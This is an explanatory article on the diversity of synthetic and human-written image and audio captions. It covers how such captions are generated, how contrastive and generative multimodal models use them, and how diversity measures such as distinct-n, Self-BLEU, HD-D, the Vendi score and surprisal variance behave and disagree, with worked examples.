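# Diversity of synthetic and human-written captions and questions, and its effect on training multimodal models

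## Captions, question-answer pairs and the models trained on them

Multimodal models are machine-learning systems that connect language with images, sound or video. They learn the connection from examples that pair text with an item, such as a photograph with its caption, a recording with a description of its sounds, or a medical scan with a question and its answer. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected about a million captions of everyday photographs from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. Some training sets are now hundreds of times larger, and hiring people to write that much text is too expensive. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, is a model that wrote the captions in about 350 million image-caption pairs for another multimodal model, *Mage-VL* (2026).

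Synthetic captions, questions and answers are those generated by a model. Researchers disagree about whether they are more or less varied than human-written ones, and about whether variety improves the models trained on them. Both disputes depend on what the texts look like and on how each kind of model uses them.

### One photograph, four descriptions

Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) print several descriptions of one web photograph in their paper on *MONET*, an open collection of about 104 million image-text pairs. The photograph shows a desk with a card for the element helium, a potted plant, pencils, scissors and twine. Its original web text is "The Periodic Table – Helium Art Board Print".

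This is alt text, which strictly means the description that a web page supplies for people who cannot see the image. *MCM-DPO* (2025) gives its purpose as concise, context-relevant access for blind and low-vision users. In practice, people write it to varying standards, and researchers use the term loosely for any text found beside an image on the web. The helium text is evidently a product name. It doesn't mention the plant or the pencils, but it identifies the card, which nobody could do from the photograph alone. Other alt text is worse. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) gives "Image Not Found" as an example.

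An annotator caption is a description that someone writes on request, usually for pay. A worker following the COCO instructions might have written "A card about helium stands on a desk beside a potted plant" for this photograph, which has no annotator caption.

Aubin and colleagues also ran several captioners (models that write descriptions of images, sounds or videos) on the image. Florence-2 produced the short caption, which begins "a desk with a potted plant, a card with the element helium", then lists the smaller objects and mentions the wall. The long caption, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, has five sentences. It covers the atomic weight on the card, the colours of the lettering, the position of each object and the light, and ends with "a clean and organised aesthetic with a touch of science and crafting". The captions describe the twine differently, as a "thread roll" in one and a ball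 of yarn with a needle in another.

In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2024) distinguish short synthetic captions of 10 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), descriptive ones of 40 to 60, and dense ones that mostly exceed 100.

A question-answer pair about the same photograph could be "What stands to the left of the card?" with the answer "A potted plant." The writer must also choose what to ask. A thousand questions about left and right may all use different nouns and still exercise only one skill.

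### Three ways of making synthetic text

The simplest way to add variety is to ask a language model to reword an existing text without seeing the image. *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (Fan, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) does this with LLaMA, an open language model. The prompt states the task, gives three example captions with their rewrites, and ends with the caption for LLaMA to reword. The example rewrites come from four sources: two chatbots, human rewriters, and pairs of COCO captions of the same photograph. LLaMA writes one new version of every caption using the examples from each source.

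One of their inputs, "man driving a car through the mountains", becomes "A man confidently navigating a winding mountain road with breathtaking views." The original doesn't mention confidence, bends or a view. These additions are plausible guesses that make the wording more varied, but they may be false. Nguyen and colleagues point out that rewording may also be of little use when the original text is not descriptive.

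Language models can also write questions without access to the image. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the five annotator captions of a COCO photograph and a list of the objects in it with their coordinates. One photograph shows people loading luggage into a car in an underground garage. GPT-4 wrote a question about the type of vehicle, with the answer "a black sport utility vehicle", and a harder question about what challenges the people face. It also wrote a long description that places three people around the car. The captions don't include that number, so GPT-4 presumably took it from the coordinates.

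A second method uses a captioner, which describes the image without using the old text. The instruction can be as simple as "Describe this image", which Aubin and colleagues gave two of their captioners. This method works for photographs with useless alt text or none at all. However, a captioner can describe a coast but often can't identify it as Liguria from the image alone, and it sometimes describes things that are not in the picture. To get several captions of one image, a researcher can sample repeatedly from one captioner, change the instruction, or use several captioners.

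The remaining method gives a multimodal language model (a language model that also takes images, audio or video as input) both the image and its existing text. For a set of a billion captions, *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) gave the model the web page's title and the alt text, with instructions to use them as a guide in describing the image and to keep any brand name they contained. Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026), in *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*, gave Qwen2-VL each image with its original caption and had it write five short captions and a paragraph of three to six sentences. A second model then scored each paragraph for faithfulness to the image, and Qwen2-VL rewrote those that scored low.

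In VeCLIP and CapsFusion, as *RICO* (2025) describes them, a captioner first writes a caption without using the alt text, and a language model then combines the caption with the alt text.

The method used to produce new captions limits how they can vary. Rewording mostly changes the phrasing, and any detail it adds is a guess. A captioning model can add visible details but loses names and context, which it may keep only if its prompt includes the original text.

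### Contrastive models

A contrastive model has two encoders, networks that turn an image and a text into lists of numbers of the same length. Training brings the lists for matching images and texts close together. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP, the best-known example for images, on 400 million image-text pairs from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLAP models do the same for sound. Radford and colleagues first tried to train the network to predict the exact words beside each image. This is hard because images appear with so many different descriptions and comments, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image to its text in a batch of *N* images and *N* texts.

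Write *x*ᵢ for the vector of image *i* and *y*ᵢ for the vector of its text, both scaled to length one, so that their product measures how similar they are. In the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, the loss that training makes small is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

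The left fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image *i* out of all the texts in the batch. The right fraction is the probability of picking the right image for text *i*. The learned number *t* sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

Take a batch of three pairs: the helium photograph, a photograph of a toy shopping cart on a laptop, and a painting of a stormy sea. Suppose the scaled similarities (*t* times the product) are these invented numbers:

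| | Helium text | Cart text | Sea text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium photograph | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Cart photograph | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Sea painting | 0 | 0 | 3 |

For the helium photograph, the probability of the correct text is e³/(e³ + e² + e⁰), or 0.71, and the negative logarithm of that is 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.17 for the cart photograph and 0.09 for the painting. The columns give the same three values in a different order, and the loss is the average of all six, 0.20. A model that couldn't distinguish matching from mismatched pairs would give all nine the same score, for a loss of log 3, or about 1.10.

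If we replace the cart text with "Things on a desk", the caption is still true of the cart, but it fits the helium photograph just as well, so the 2 in the table might become a 3. That would raise the loss to 0.33. The formula counts every other text in the batch as wrong, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "noisy and imperfect". Their alternative judges each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, but it keeps that assumption. A caption therefore has to distinguish its image from the others as well as be true, which is one reason to expect variety across a whole dataset to matter.

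Training can also use several different texts for a single image. Fan and colleagues pick one at random from the original and its rewrites each time the image comes up in training. Ghazanfari and colleagues put all of an image's texts in the same batch and count each as correct. In both cases, CLIP's text encoder takes at most 77 tokens, which would cut off the end of most dense captions.

One of the two usual tests of a contrastive model is zero-shot classification, which assigns an item to the class whose name has the closest embedding, without any training on those classes. Radford and colleagues put each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", encode the sentences and the image, and choose the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. The sentence helps because a class name alone can be ambiguous. For example, "boxer" is a breed of dog in one of their test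 sets, but a text encoder could as easily represent the word as meaning an athlete.

Retrieval is the task of finding the item that matches a given text, or the text that matches a given item. Recall@*k* is the share of queries whose match is among the first *k* results. If 1,000 captions serve as queries, and the right photograph comes first for 600 and in the first five for 850, Recall@1 is 60% and Recall@5 is 85%. Nguyen and colleagues average Recall@1 over the two directions, while others report each direction separately. Scores also depend heavily on the size of the pool searched. Ghazanfari and colleagues search all 31,000 images of the Flickr30k dataset instead of the customary 1,000, so their scores can't be meaningfully compared with scores from the smaller pool. A caption that fits a photograph well still counts as a miss if it belongs to another photograph.

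### Models that write and models that draw

A multimodal language model learns by predicting the next word. In LLaVA, the model of Liu and colleagues, an encoder turns the image into vectors that the language model handles like words. The question follows, and the model then assigns a probability to each token of the answer, given the image, the question and the answer so far:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{image},\text{question})=\prod_{i} p(a_i\mid \text{image},\text{question},a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

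Training increases this product. Only the answer tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to answer questions but not to ask them. A caption is treated as the answer to a request to describe the image.

A model that generates text is trained to produce every word of the answer, including stock phrases. Wording therefore affects it in a way that it does not affect a contrastive model, which outputs no text. In all six examples that Aubin and colleagues print, the Florence-2 caption opens with "The image shows", and a model trained on enough such captions would presumably learn to open that way too.

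Text-to-image models work in the opposite direction, from caption to image. In the version that Aubin and colleagues train, one network compresses the image and a language model encodes the caption. Noise is added to the compressed image during training, and another network learns to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. To make a new image, the finished model starts from pure noise and a user's prompt. An inaccurate caption teaches the model to draw the wrong thing. A caption that is accurate for the full image may also mention objects that cropping removes, so *i1* (2026), an open recipe for such models, crops each image before captioning it. Users type both short and long prompts, and a model trained only on one captioner's paragraphs may handle prompts of other lengths or styles badly.

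### Two questions and two standards of comparison

Given a measure of diversity, one can compare how varied synthetic and human text are without training a model, but finding out whether variety helps a model requires training one. Varied captions and a better model are not reliable evidence of each other, though people often infer one from the other. Radford and colleagues found that many photographs in one large public collection had automatic filenames such as 20160716\_113957.JPG for titles. Hardly any two of those filenames are alike, so by a crude count of different words they are about as varied as text can be, but a model can learn nothing about the pictures from them.

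The reverse inference fails because a switch from alt text to synthetic captions changes several things at once: how well the text fits the image (its alignment), its length, its accuracy and its variety. If the model improves, any of these could be the cause. A clean test would have to vary one and hold the others still. (Repeated training on model output, which can end in the degradation known as model collapse, is a separate matter again.)

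The term "human-written" is also ambiguous, because annotators write captions under instructions. COCO's strict instructions required annotators to write at least eight words, describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. Annotators could not give people proper names, guess at the past or future, or begin with "There is". Much of the similarity among COCO captions may come from these rules rather than from the annotators.

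Different annotation instructions produce different captions. For the *HL Dataset* (2023), annotators gave their own interpretation of where the scene in each COCO photograph was and why the people in it were acting as they were. For *DOCCI* (2024), annotators noted key features, wrote a draft and then expanded it, which produced descriptions of 100 words and more. The guidelines collected in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) differ on how much annotators may infer. One set restricts the caption to what the image displays, while another lets the annotator write "families" for a mix of children and adults.

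Alt text has no such rules. It can contain people's names, which COCO forbids, as well as places, product names, error messages and filenames, some of which no person wrote. A set of synthetic captions could easily be more varied than COCO but less varied than alt text, so two researchers who each compared it with only one of them would seem to contradict each other. COCO also has five captions by different people for each photograph, so researchers can measure how much descriptions of the same scene vary. A web image usually has only one alt text, so they can compare only the variety of whole datasets.

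## How the diversity of a set of texts is measured

A measure of diversity applies to a set of texts, which may be the five captions of one photograph or the captions of a whole dataset. In *Measuring the Diversity of Automatic Image Descriptions* (2018), van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen call variety among the descriptions of one image "local" and variety across a corpus "global"; plainer names are within-item diversity and corpus diversity. A captioner can have either without the other. If it writes five very different sentences about a dog on a beach, then uses the same five for every other dog on a beach, its within-item diversity is high and its corpus diversity is low. Corpus diversity also depends on the pictures, since accurate captions for ten thousand photographs of one car park can't vary much.

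Measures of lexical diversity compare the wording of texts, while measures of semantic diversity are meant to compare their meanings. For example, "A dog runs along the beach" and "The hound is sprinting over the sand" share only the word "the" but describe the same scene. "The cup is left of the plate" and "The cup is right of the plate" differ by one word but describe different scenes.

### Counting words and phrases

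The simplest measure is vocabulary size, *V*, the number of different words in the set. Dividing it by the total number of words, *n*, gives the type-token ratio, *V*/*n*. Distinct-2 is the same ratio for pairs of neighbouring words, Distinct-3 for runs of three, and so on:

$$\text{Distinct-}k=\frac{\text{number of different }k\text{-word sequences}}{\text{number of all }k\text{-word sequences}}$$

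This family of measures is usually called distinct-n. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, compute it over a whole dataset of short stories. For questions about long documents, they compute it for each document separately and add up the results, which makes it a within-item measure. Some researchers report only the numerator, such as the number of unique trigrams (three-word sequences). Others report the share of unique captions, which is the number of different captions divided by the total number of captions.

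Here are two invented sets of captions for the same three photographs:

| Photograph | Short set | Wordy set |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | A dog on a beach | The image shows a brown dog running on a sandy beach |
| Buses | Two red buses | The image shows two red buses on a busy city street |
| Angler | A man fishing | The image shows a man fishing on a quiet lake |

Leaving out phrases that run over from one caption into the next, the scores are:

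| Measure | Short set | Wordy set |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 11 | 32 |
| Vocabulary size | 9 | 20 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Unique trigrams | 5 | 23 |
| Share of unique captions | 100% | 100% |

The wordy set is more varied by vocabulary size but less varied by type-token ratio. Both results are correct, because the wordy captions contain more different words but also repeat "The image shows" every time. The share of unique captions doesn't settle which set is more varied, because changing a single word is enough to make a caption unique. None of these measures accounts for meaning, so "bus" and "coach" count as no more alike than "bus" and "trout".

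Measures of diversity can also disagree when applied to real captioning systems. Van Miltenburg and colleagues compared nine systems from 2016 and 2017 on COCO photographs, and counted how many of their captions did not occur in the training data. The system with the largest share of new captions, 90.5%, used only 953 different words, while the one with the largest vocabulary, 2,611 words, had 80.5% new captions. A caption that is absent from the training data also counts as new even if the system repeats it for a hundred photographs.

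### Why longer texts look more repetitive

People soon run out of new words. The more text there is, the more of each additional sentence consists of words that have already appeared. Heaps' law is an empirical formula for this:

$$V=K\,n^{b}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{V}{n}=K\,n^{b-1}$$

*K* and *b* depend on the kind of text. In English corpora, *K* is typically between 10 and 100, and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6. If *b* is 0.6, a text four times as long has about 2.3 times the vocabulary (4^0.6), so its type-token ratio is about 43% lower (4^−0.4 ≈ 0.57), even if the writer is no more repetitive. For example, if *K* is 20, 10,000 words contain about 5,000 different ones, a ratio of 0.50, and 40,000 words contain about 11,500, a ratio of 0.29.

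The same thing happens when captions get longer. If one captioner's descriptions are ten times as long as another's and both follow this curve, the longer ones have four times the vocabulary and a 60% lower ratio. COCO's annotator captions average about 11 words and dense synthetic captions often exceed 100, so a raw comparison between them mostly reflects their difference in length.

Adding captions has the same effect as lengthening them. In the COCO data that van Miltenburg and colleagues used, a set with one annotator caption per photograph has about 9,200 different words on average, while the set with all five captions has 17,557. Five times as much text therefore had 1.9 times the vocabulary, which fits Heaps' law with *b* at about 0.40, and the type-token ratio must have fallen by about 62%.

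Shortening news articles raises their measured diversity, even though the writers are the same. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports the sum of Distinct-1 to Distinct-4, which can be at most 4, for a sample of articles that average 452 words. The sum is 2.64 for the full articles and 3.04 for their first three sentences. In *Measurement of Lexical Diversity in Children's Spoken Language*, children with expressive language disorder even have a higher type-token ratio than typically developing children, presumably because they say less.

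Length can also raise a score. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) notes that DSI, a semantic score for stories, is higher for longer ones. To correct for this, it ranks each story only against others of the same length, using a reference set of 800,000 stories from two language models.

### Measures that correct for length

One correction is to compute the type-token ratio on pieces of fixed size and average the results. Van Miltenburg and colleagues use pieces of 1,000 words. Another measure is MTLD, short for Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity. *HEAL-Summ*, a project on summarising health information, describes it as the average length of the runs of words over which the type-token ratio stays above a threshold, commonly 0.72. In the wordy set above, the ratio is 0.91 at the end of the first caption. The second "The image shows" lowers it to 0.71, so the first run ends after 14 words. MTLD therefore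 depends on the order of the captions, and it will usually be lower if the five captions of each photograph are next to each other in the file.

HD-D does not depend on order. It is the type-token ratio one would expect in a random sample of 42 words from the text. If word *w* occurs *f* times among the *n* words, then

$$\text{HD-D}=\frac{1}{42}\sum_{w}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-f_w}{42}}{\binom{n}{42}}\right]$$

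The bracket is the probability that *w* appears at least once in the sample. On the news articles in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, HD-D is 0.896 for the full text and 0.892 for the first three sentences, so length hardly affects it. The drawback is that HD-D doesn't measure phrases, so shuffling all the words of a dataset into nonsense would leave it unchanged.

A third approach, from *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022), divides the number of different words in a text by the number expected in a random text of the same length. If the language has *M* words, all equally likely, the expected number in a text of *n* words is *M*(1 − (1 − 1/*M*)^*n*). *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result length-independent, which is a bit strong, because real words are far from equally likely. With *M* = 30,000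 and the two Heaps' law texts above, the corrected score falls from 0.59 to 0.52 as the text grows fourfold, a drop of about 12%, compared with 43% without the correction.

### Phrases shared between captions

Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set overlap. BLEU is a score from machine translation for how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in one or more reference texts. For Self-BLEU, every text in the set *T* takes its turn against all the others:

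$$\text{Self-BLEU}(T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s\in T}\text{BLEU}\left(s,\;T\setminus\{s\}\right)$$

A lower Self-BLEU score means more variety. Ten thousand captions make about 50 million pairs, and *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that this quadratic growth in comparisons makes Self-BLEU impractical for large collections. Researchers can score a sample instead, but the score then depends on the sample's size, since every added caption is one more place where a phrase might occur. The other weakness is that two captions that describe the same thing in different words count as different.

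*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends reporting the compression ratio along with it, which takes less computation. This ratio is the size of the text file divided by its size after compression with gzip, which shortens repeated strings. When computed on parts of speech instead of words, it also reflects repeated sentence patterns. "A brown dog on a sandy beach" and "A red bus on a busy street" have the same pattern, although most of their words differ. On news summaries, this version showed more differences between journalists' writing and language models' writing than any other score.

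### Distances between meanings

To compare meanings, researchers use a text encoder that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, called embeddings. The most common score is the mean pairwise distance. For *m* texts with embeddings *e*, it is

$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

Duplicates have little effect on an average over pairs of texts. In a set of 1,000 texts with nothing in common, every distance is 1, so the mean distance is 1. If the set instead consists of 100 such texts, each appearing ten times, the mean is still 0.991, because nearly all pairs contain two different texts.

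The Vendi score deals with this case much better. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where a similar formula gives the effective number of species in a population. One chooses a similarity that is 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones, and enters it for every pair of texts in an *m* × *m* matrix *S*. (The similarity function must also be positive semidefinite, which rules out negative eigenvalues.) If λ₁, …, λₘ are the eigenvalues of *S*/*m*, the score is the exponential of their entropy:

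$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and act as the shares of independent groups of texts. For four unrelated texts, *S* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All four eigenvalues of *S*/4 are then 1/4, the entropy is log 4, and the score is 4. For two pairs of identical texts, the matrix is

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

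The eigenvalues of *S*/4 are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, so the score is 2 and the duplicates add nothing to it. Partial similarity gives values in between. For example, two texts with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 texts. In the example of the copied texts, the Vendi score is 1,000 for the original set and 100 for the copies.

The score's meaning depends on the similarity function. Friedman and Dieng computed it for the five annotator captions of each COCO photograph, using the overlap in words and short phrases as the similarity. The average was 4.88 out of a possible 5. A captioning model trained on COCO scored only about 3 when it generated its five most probable sentences with a standard search method. The 4.88 shows that annotators hardly ever repeat each other's phrasing, but they were all describing the same picture, so a similarity function based on meaning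 would presumably give a much lower score.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 embedding-based scores ranked sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences by diversity. The sets differed in the number of topics (from 10 to 50), how evenly the sentences were divided among the topics, or how many fields the topics came from. Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance because several other scores did better, both on these sentences and on simulated data.

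However, the results depended on the encoder. Mean pairwise distance tracked the number of topics poorly with two of the three semantic encoders and reasonably well with the third. No score could measure semantic diversity with an encoder that represents writing style. The test also covered only single English sentences, so it's unclear how well the ranking holds for paragraph-long captions.

Other scores use the probabilities that a language model assigns to words, among them surprisal variance and caption sampling perplexity.

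### Making a comparison fair

Two sets of captions are comparable if they describe the same items, their writers had the same instructions, and they contain the same number of words. Otherwise a difference in diversity may come from, for example, COCO's ban on proper names. For within-item diversity, each item also needs the same number of captions. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had one caption per photograph from each system and five from annotators, so they scored the annotator captions as five separate sets and averaged the scores.

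Comparing sets at an equal number of words can mean comparing different numbers of photographs. In the invented example, the three short captions have 11 words in total, as many as the first wordy caption alone. That caption has 10 different words and the short set has 9, so the wordy set scores higher, but with one photograph against three. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* instead cuts every text to the length of the shortest, which it calls a crude method. This can work especially badly for captions that start with the same words. If every caption is cut to three words, the wordy ones all become "The image shows", with 3 different words out of 9, while the short set has 8 out of 9.

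A better method is to draw whole captions at random from the same photographs until each sample reaches the word budget, and to average the scores over many draws. Shorter captions will cover more photographs, which raises their score, so it makes sense to also report the result for equal numbers of photographs. The Vendi score needs to be computed on equal numbers of texts, because it can't exceed the number of texts in the sample. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, computed it on 10,000 instructions from each dataset they compared, and also reported MTLD.

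### Errors and disagreements in speaking-style captions

None of these measures takes the image or the sound into account. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise would get a high Vendi score, and it would also score high on mean pairwise distance and distinct-n. Every misspelling adds a word to the vocabulary. If ten photographs all show a dog on grass, accurate captions will be much alike, and a captioner can raise nearly every score by inventing a frisbee in one caption and a collar in another. Invented details would lower the scores only if the captioner repeated them everywhere, as it might with "a sense of calm". The coverage score of van Miltenburg and colleagues is a partial safeguard, since it counts only words that annotators also used. It excludes misspellings, but "frisbee" still counts, even for a picture without one.

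A set of captions from October 2026 illustrates both this problem and how far the measures can disagree. Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, had models describe how people speak in recordings, including their pitch, accent and emotion. The reference captions are synthetic too: Llama-3.1-8B wrote them from descriptive tags and a transcript, without hearing the speech. For the hallucination score, from 0 to 10, three language models compared each caption with the tags and judged how much of it was false or invented. These are six of the fourteen caption sets:

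| Caption set | HD-D | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Mean length | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference captions | 0.771 | 0.304 | 0.152 | 0.310 | 34.9 | 0.22 |
| Audio-Flamingo-Next | 0.885 | 0.128 | 0.330 | 0.501 | 46.8 | 5.54 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.836 | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.439 | 86.2 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.856 | 0.064 | 0.343 | 0.610 | 134 | 3.86 |
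| MOSS-Audio | 0.836 | 0.048 | 0.342 | 0.631 | 56.6 | 5.50 |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM | 0.782 | 0.083 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 29.9 | 1.26 |

Each of the four diversity measures ranks a different one of the fourteen sets first. Audio-Flamingo-Next has the highest HD-D but comes eighth by Self-BLEU. A captioner that uses a large vocabulary but repeats a few phrases would produce that pattern. Longer captions should lower Distinct-2, but Qwen3-Omni practically matches MOSS-Audio on it with captions more than twice as long. If both models described the same recordings, Qwen3-Omni would probably score well above MOSS-Audio in samples with the same number of words.

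The choice of measure can also change the answer to a practical question, such as whether training on more varied captions makes a model's own captions more varied. Chandra and colleagues trained one version of a model called SALMONN on a single overall caption per recording and another on six captions about different aspects of the voice. The six-caption version's output was clearly more varied by Self-BLEU (0.206 against 0.315, where lower means more varied) but not by HD-D (0.776 against 0.786, where higher means more varied). Its Distinct-3 was also slightly lower, even though its captions were shorter, which should have raised the score.

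Qwen2-Audio has the most varied captions by Self-BLEU and the worst hallucination score. The reference captions are far more repetitive and have almost no errors, partly because the judges checked them against the same tags that Llama had used to write them. MERaLiON-AudioLLM has a low Self-BLEU and few hallucinations, so varied captions need not be false. But it also shares the lowest score for agreement with the tags, 3.62 out of 10, presumably because its captions leave out most of what the tags describe.

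## Human and model captions of the same photographs

A few years ago, captioning models wrote less varied captions than people. Van Miltenburg and colleagues tested nine systems, and all had much smaller vocabularies than the human annotators. Their type-token ratios were also lower (0.14 to 0.24, against 0.32 for the annotators), even though their captions were shorter.

Current models write much more. Ilinykh and Dobnik (2025), in *Surprisal reveals diversity gaps in image captioning*, compared Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, InternVL3-78B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B with human annotators on 5,000 COCO photographs. Each model wrote one caption per photograph, to give five model captions alongside the five from annotators. The models captioned the photographs once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, and once with nucleus sampling, which draws the next word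 at random from the most probable ones. Here, those words together made up 92% of the probability.

| Captions | Mean length in words | Different words | Type-token ratio | Same ratio for word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 10.4 | 7,252 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Models, greedy | 39.2 | 10,783 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Models, nucleus | 40.0 | 13,082 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

The models used far more distinct words than the annotators, but in almost four times as much text. If the annotators' vocabulary had kept growing at the rate seen in COCO's validation captions (Heaps' law with *b* = 0.40), they would have used about 12,300 distinct words in a text as long as the captions generated with greedy decoding. That is more than the models used with greedy decoding and slightly less than they used with nucleus sampling.

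Ilinykh and Dobnik computed the two ratios on stretches of 1,000 words to correct for length, and concluded that most of the models' apparent richness comes from verbosity. They are probably right, though the correction may slightly understate the models' diversity. If the captions in the file are grouped by photograph, 1,000 words cover about 19 photographs for the annotators and only five for the models. Five captions of one photograph share many words, so covering fewer photographs would lower the models' ratios. That would also explain why the pooled greedy ratio is 0.29 when four of the five models score between 0.38 and 0.46 on their own.

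### Surprisal variance

Ilinykh and Dobnik's main measure depends on how predictable each caption is. It needs a scorer, a language model that assigns a probability to every word given the words before it. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a word with a probability of 1/10 has a surprisal of 2.3 and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9. Averaging over the *n* words of a caption *c* gives one number for the whole caption:

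$$s(c)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Each photograph then has five such numbers for its annotator captions and five for its model captions, and the surprisal variance is the variance within each group. Suppose the annotator captions of one photograph score 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12, and the model captions 8, 8, 9, 10 and 10. Both groups average 9, but the sample variance (which divides by four) is 5 for the annotators and 1 for the models. Ilinykh and Dobnik average these variances over all 5,000 photographs and test the difference between people and models.

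The measure tracks how much captions differ in predictability, not in content. Five captions about five different objects would score zero if they were all equally predictable, while a set with one garbled caption and four normal ones would score very high.

Ilinykh and Dobnik used two kinds of scorer. The first predicts each word from the one before it (a bigram model) or the two before it (a trigram model). For each photograph, they trained a new one on the 49,990 captions of all the other photographs, half written by people and half by models. They call this scorer balanced, but models wrote about 79% of the words in its training text because their captions were longer. The second scorer is GPT-2, an older language model trained on general English web text.

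| Scorer | Decoding | Annotators | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | Greedy | 5.20 (5.04) | 2.17 (2.00) |
| Trigram | Greedy | 7.39 (6.04) | 3.71 (3.04) |
| Bigram | Nucleus | 5.03 (4.95) | 4.08 (3.30) |
| Trigram | Nucleus | 7.34 (6.09) | 6.74 (4.49) |
| GPT-2 small | Greedy | 1.57 (1.52) | 2.02 (1.32) |
| GPT-2 small | Nucleus | 1.57 (1.52) | 2.91 (24.79) |

The brackets give the standard deviation across photographs. Under the bigram scorer, annotators vary 2.4 times as much as greedy models. Under GPT-2 they vary less than the models, and two larger versions of GPT-2 give the same result. The captions are the same, so whether annotators or models are more varied depends here on which scorer is used.

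In Ilinykh and Dobnik's results, nucleus sampling narrows the first gap from a ratio of 2.4 to 1.2 for bigrams and from 2.0 to 1.1 for trigrams. They say the gap narrows "only slightly", but the change seems larger than that. The remaining differences are statistically significant, but with 5,000 photographs even tiny differences would be.

The last row of the table is hard to trust. A variance can't be negative, so a standard deviation of almost 25 around a mean of 2.9 implies that a few photographs have very large values. Qwen's captions are probably the cause. They sometimes included emoji codes and Chinese characters, and the clean-up removed everything except basic English letters, digits, punctuation and spaces, which may have left fragments to which GPT-2 assigned very low probabilities. Qwen's captions also had to be at least 50 tokens long, and Ilinykh and Dobnik report no such minimum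 for the other models. The greedy captions show no such outliers, so they are better evidence for the reversal.

Qwen also accounts for much of what nucleus sampling does under the bigram scorer:

| Model | Mean length, greedy | Variance across photographs, greedy | Mean surprisal, greedy | Mean surprisal, nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.4 | 3.58 | 8.86 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 2.55 | 8.73 | 9.15 |
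| InternVL3 | 15.6 | 3.13 | 8.00 | 8.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.1 | 1.44 | 8.18 | 8.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43.2 | 3.12 | 10.16 | 12.09 |

With nucleus sampling, Qwen's average moves even further from the other four. By a rough calculation from these averages, that shift explains more than half of the rise in the models' variance from 2.17 to 4.08, so much of the variety that nucleus sampling seems to add comes from one model.

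### What caption length can explain

Ilinykh and Dobnik don't test whether length alone could produce their first result. Arithmetic on their figures suggests that it could, but this isn't an experimental test.

An average over a few words is noisier than an average over many. If the surprisals of the words in a caption are independent and have a variance of σ², their average over *n* words has a variance of σ²/*n*. The variance of this average would then be four times as large for 10-word captions as for 40-word captions, even if people and models chose their words in the same way. Using the five models' separate mean lengths instead of the pooled mean lowers the expected factor to about 2.8, and the uneven lengths of Llama's captions would lower it further. The observed factor is 2.4. With nucleus sampling, the expected factor is about 3.0 but the observed factor is only 1.2, so at equal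 lengths the nucleus captions might well be more variable than the annotators'.

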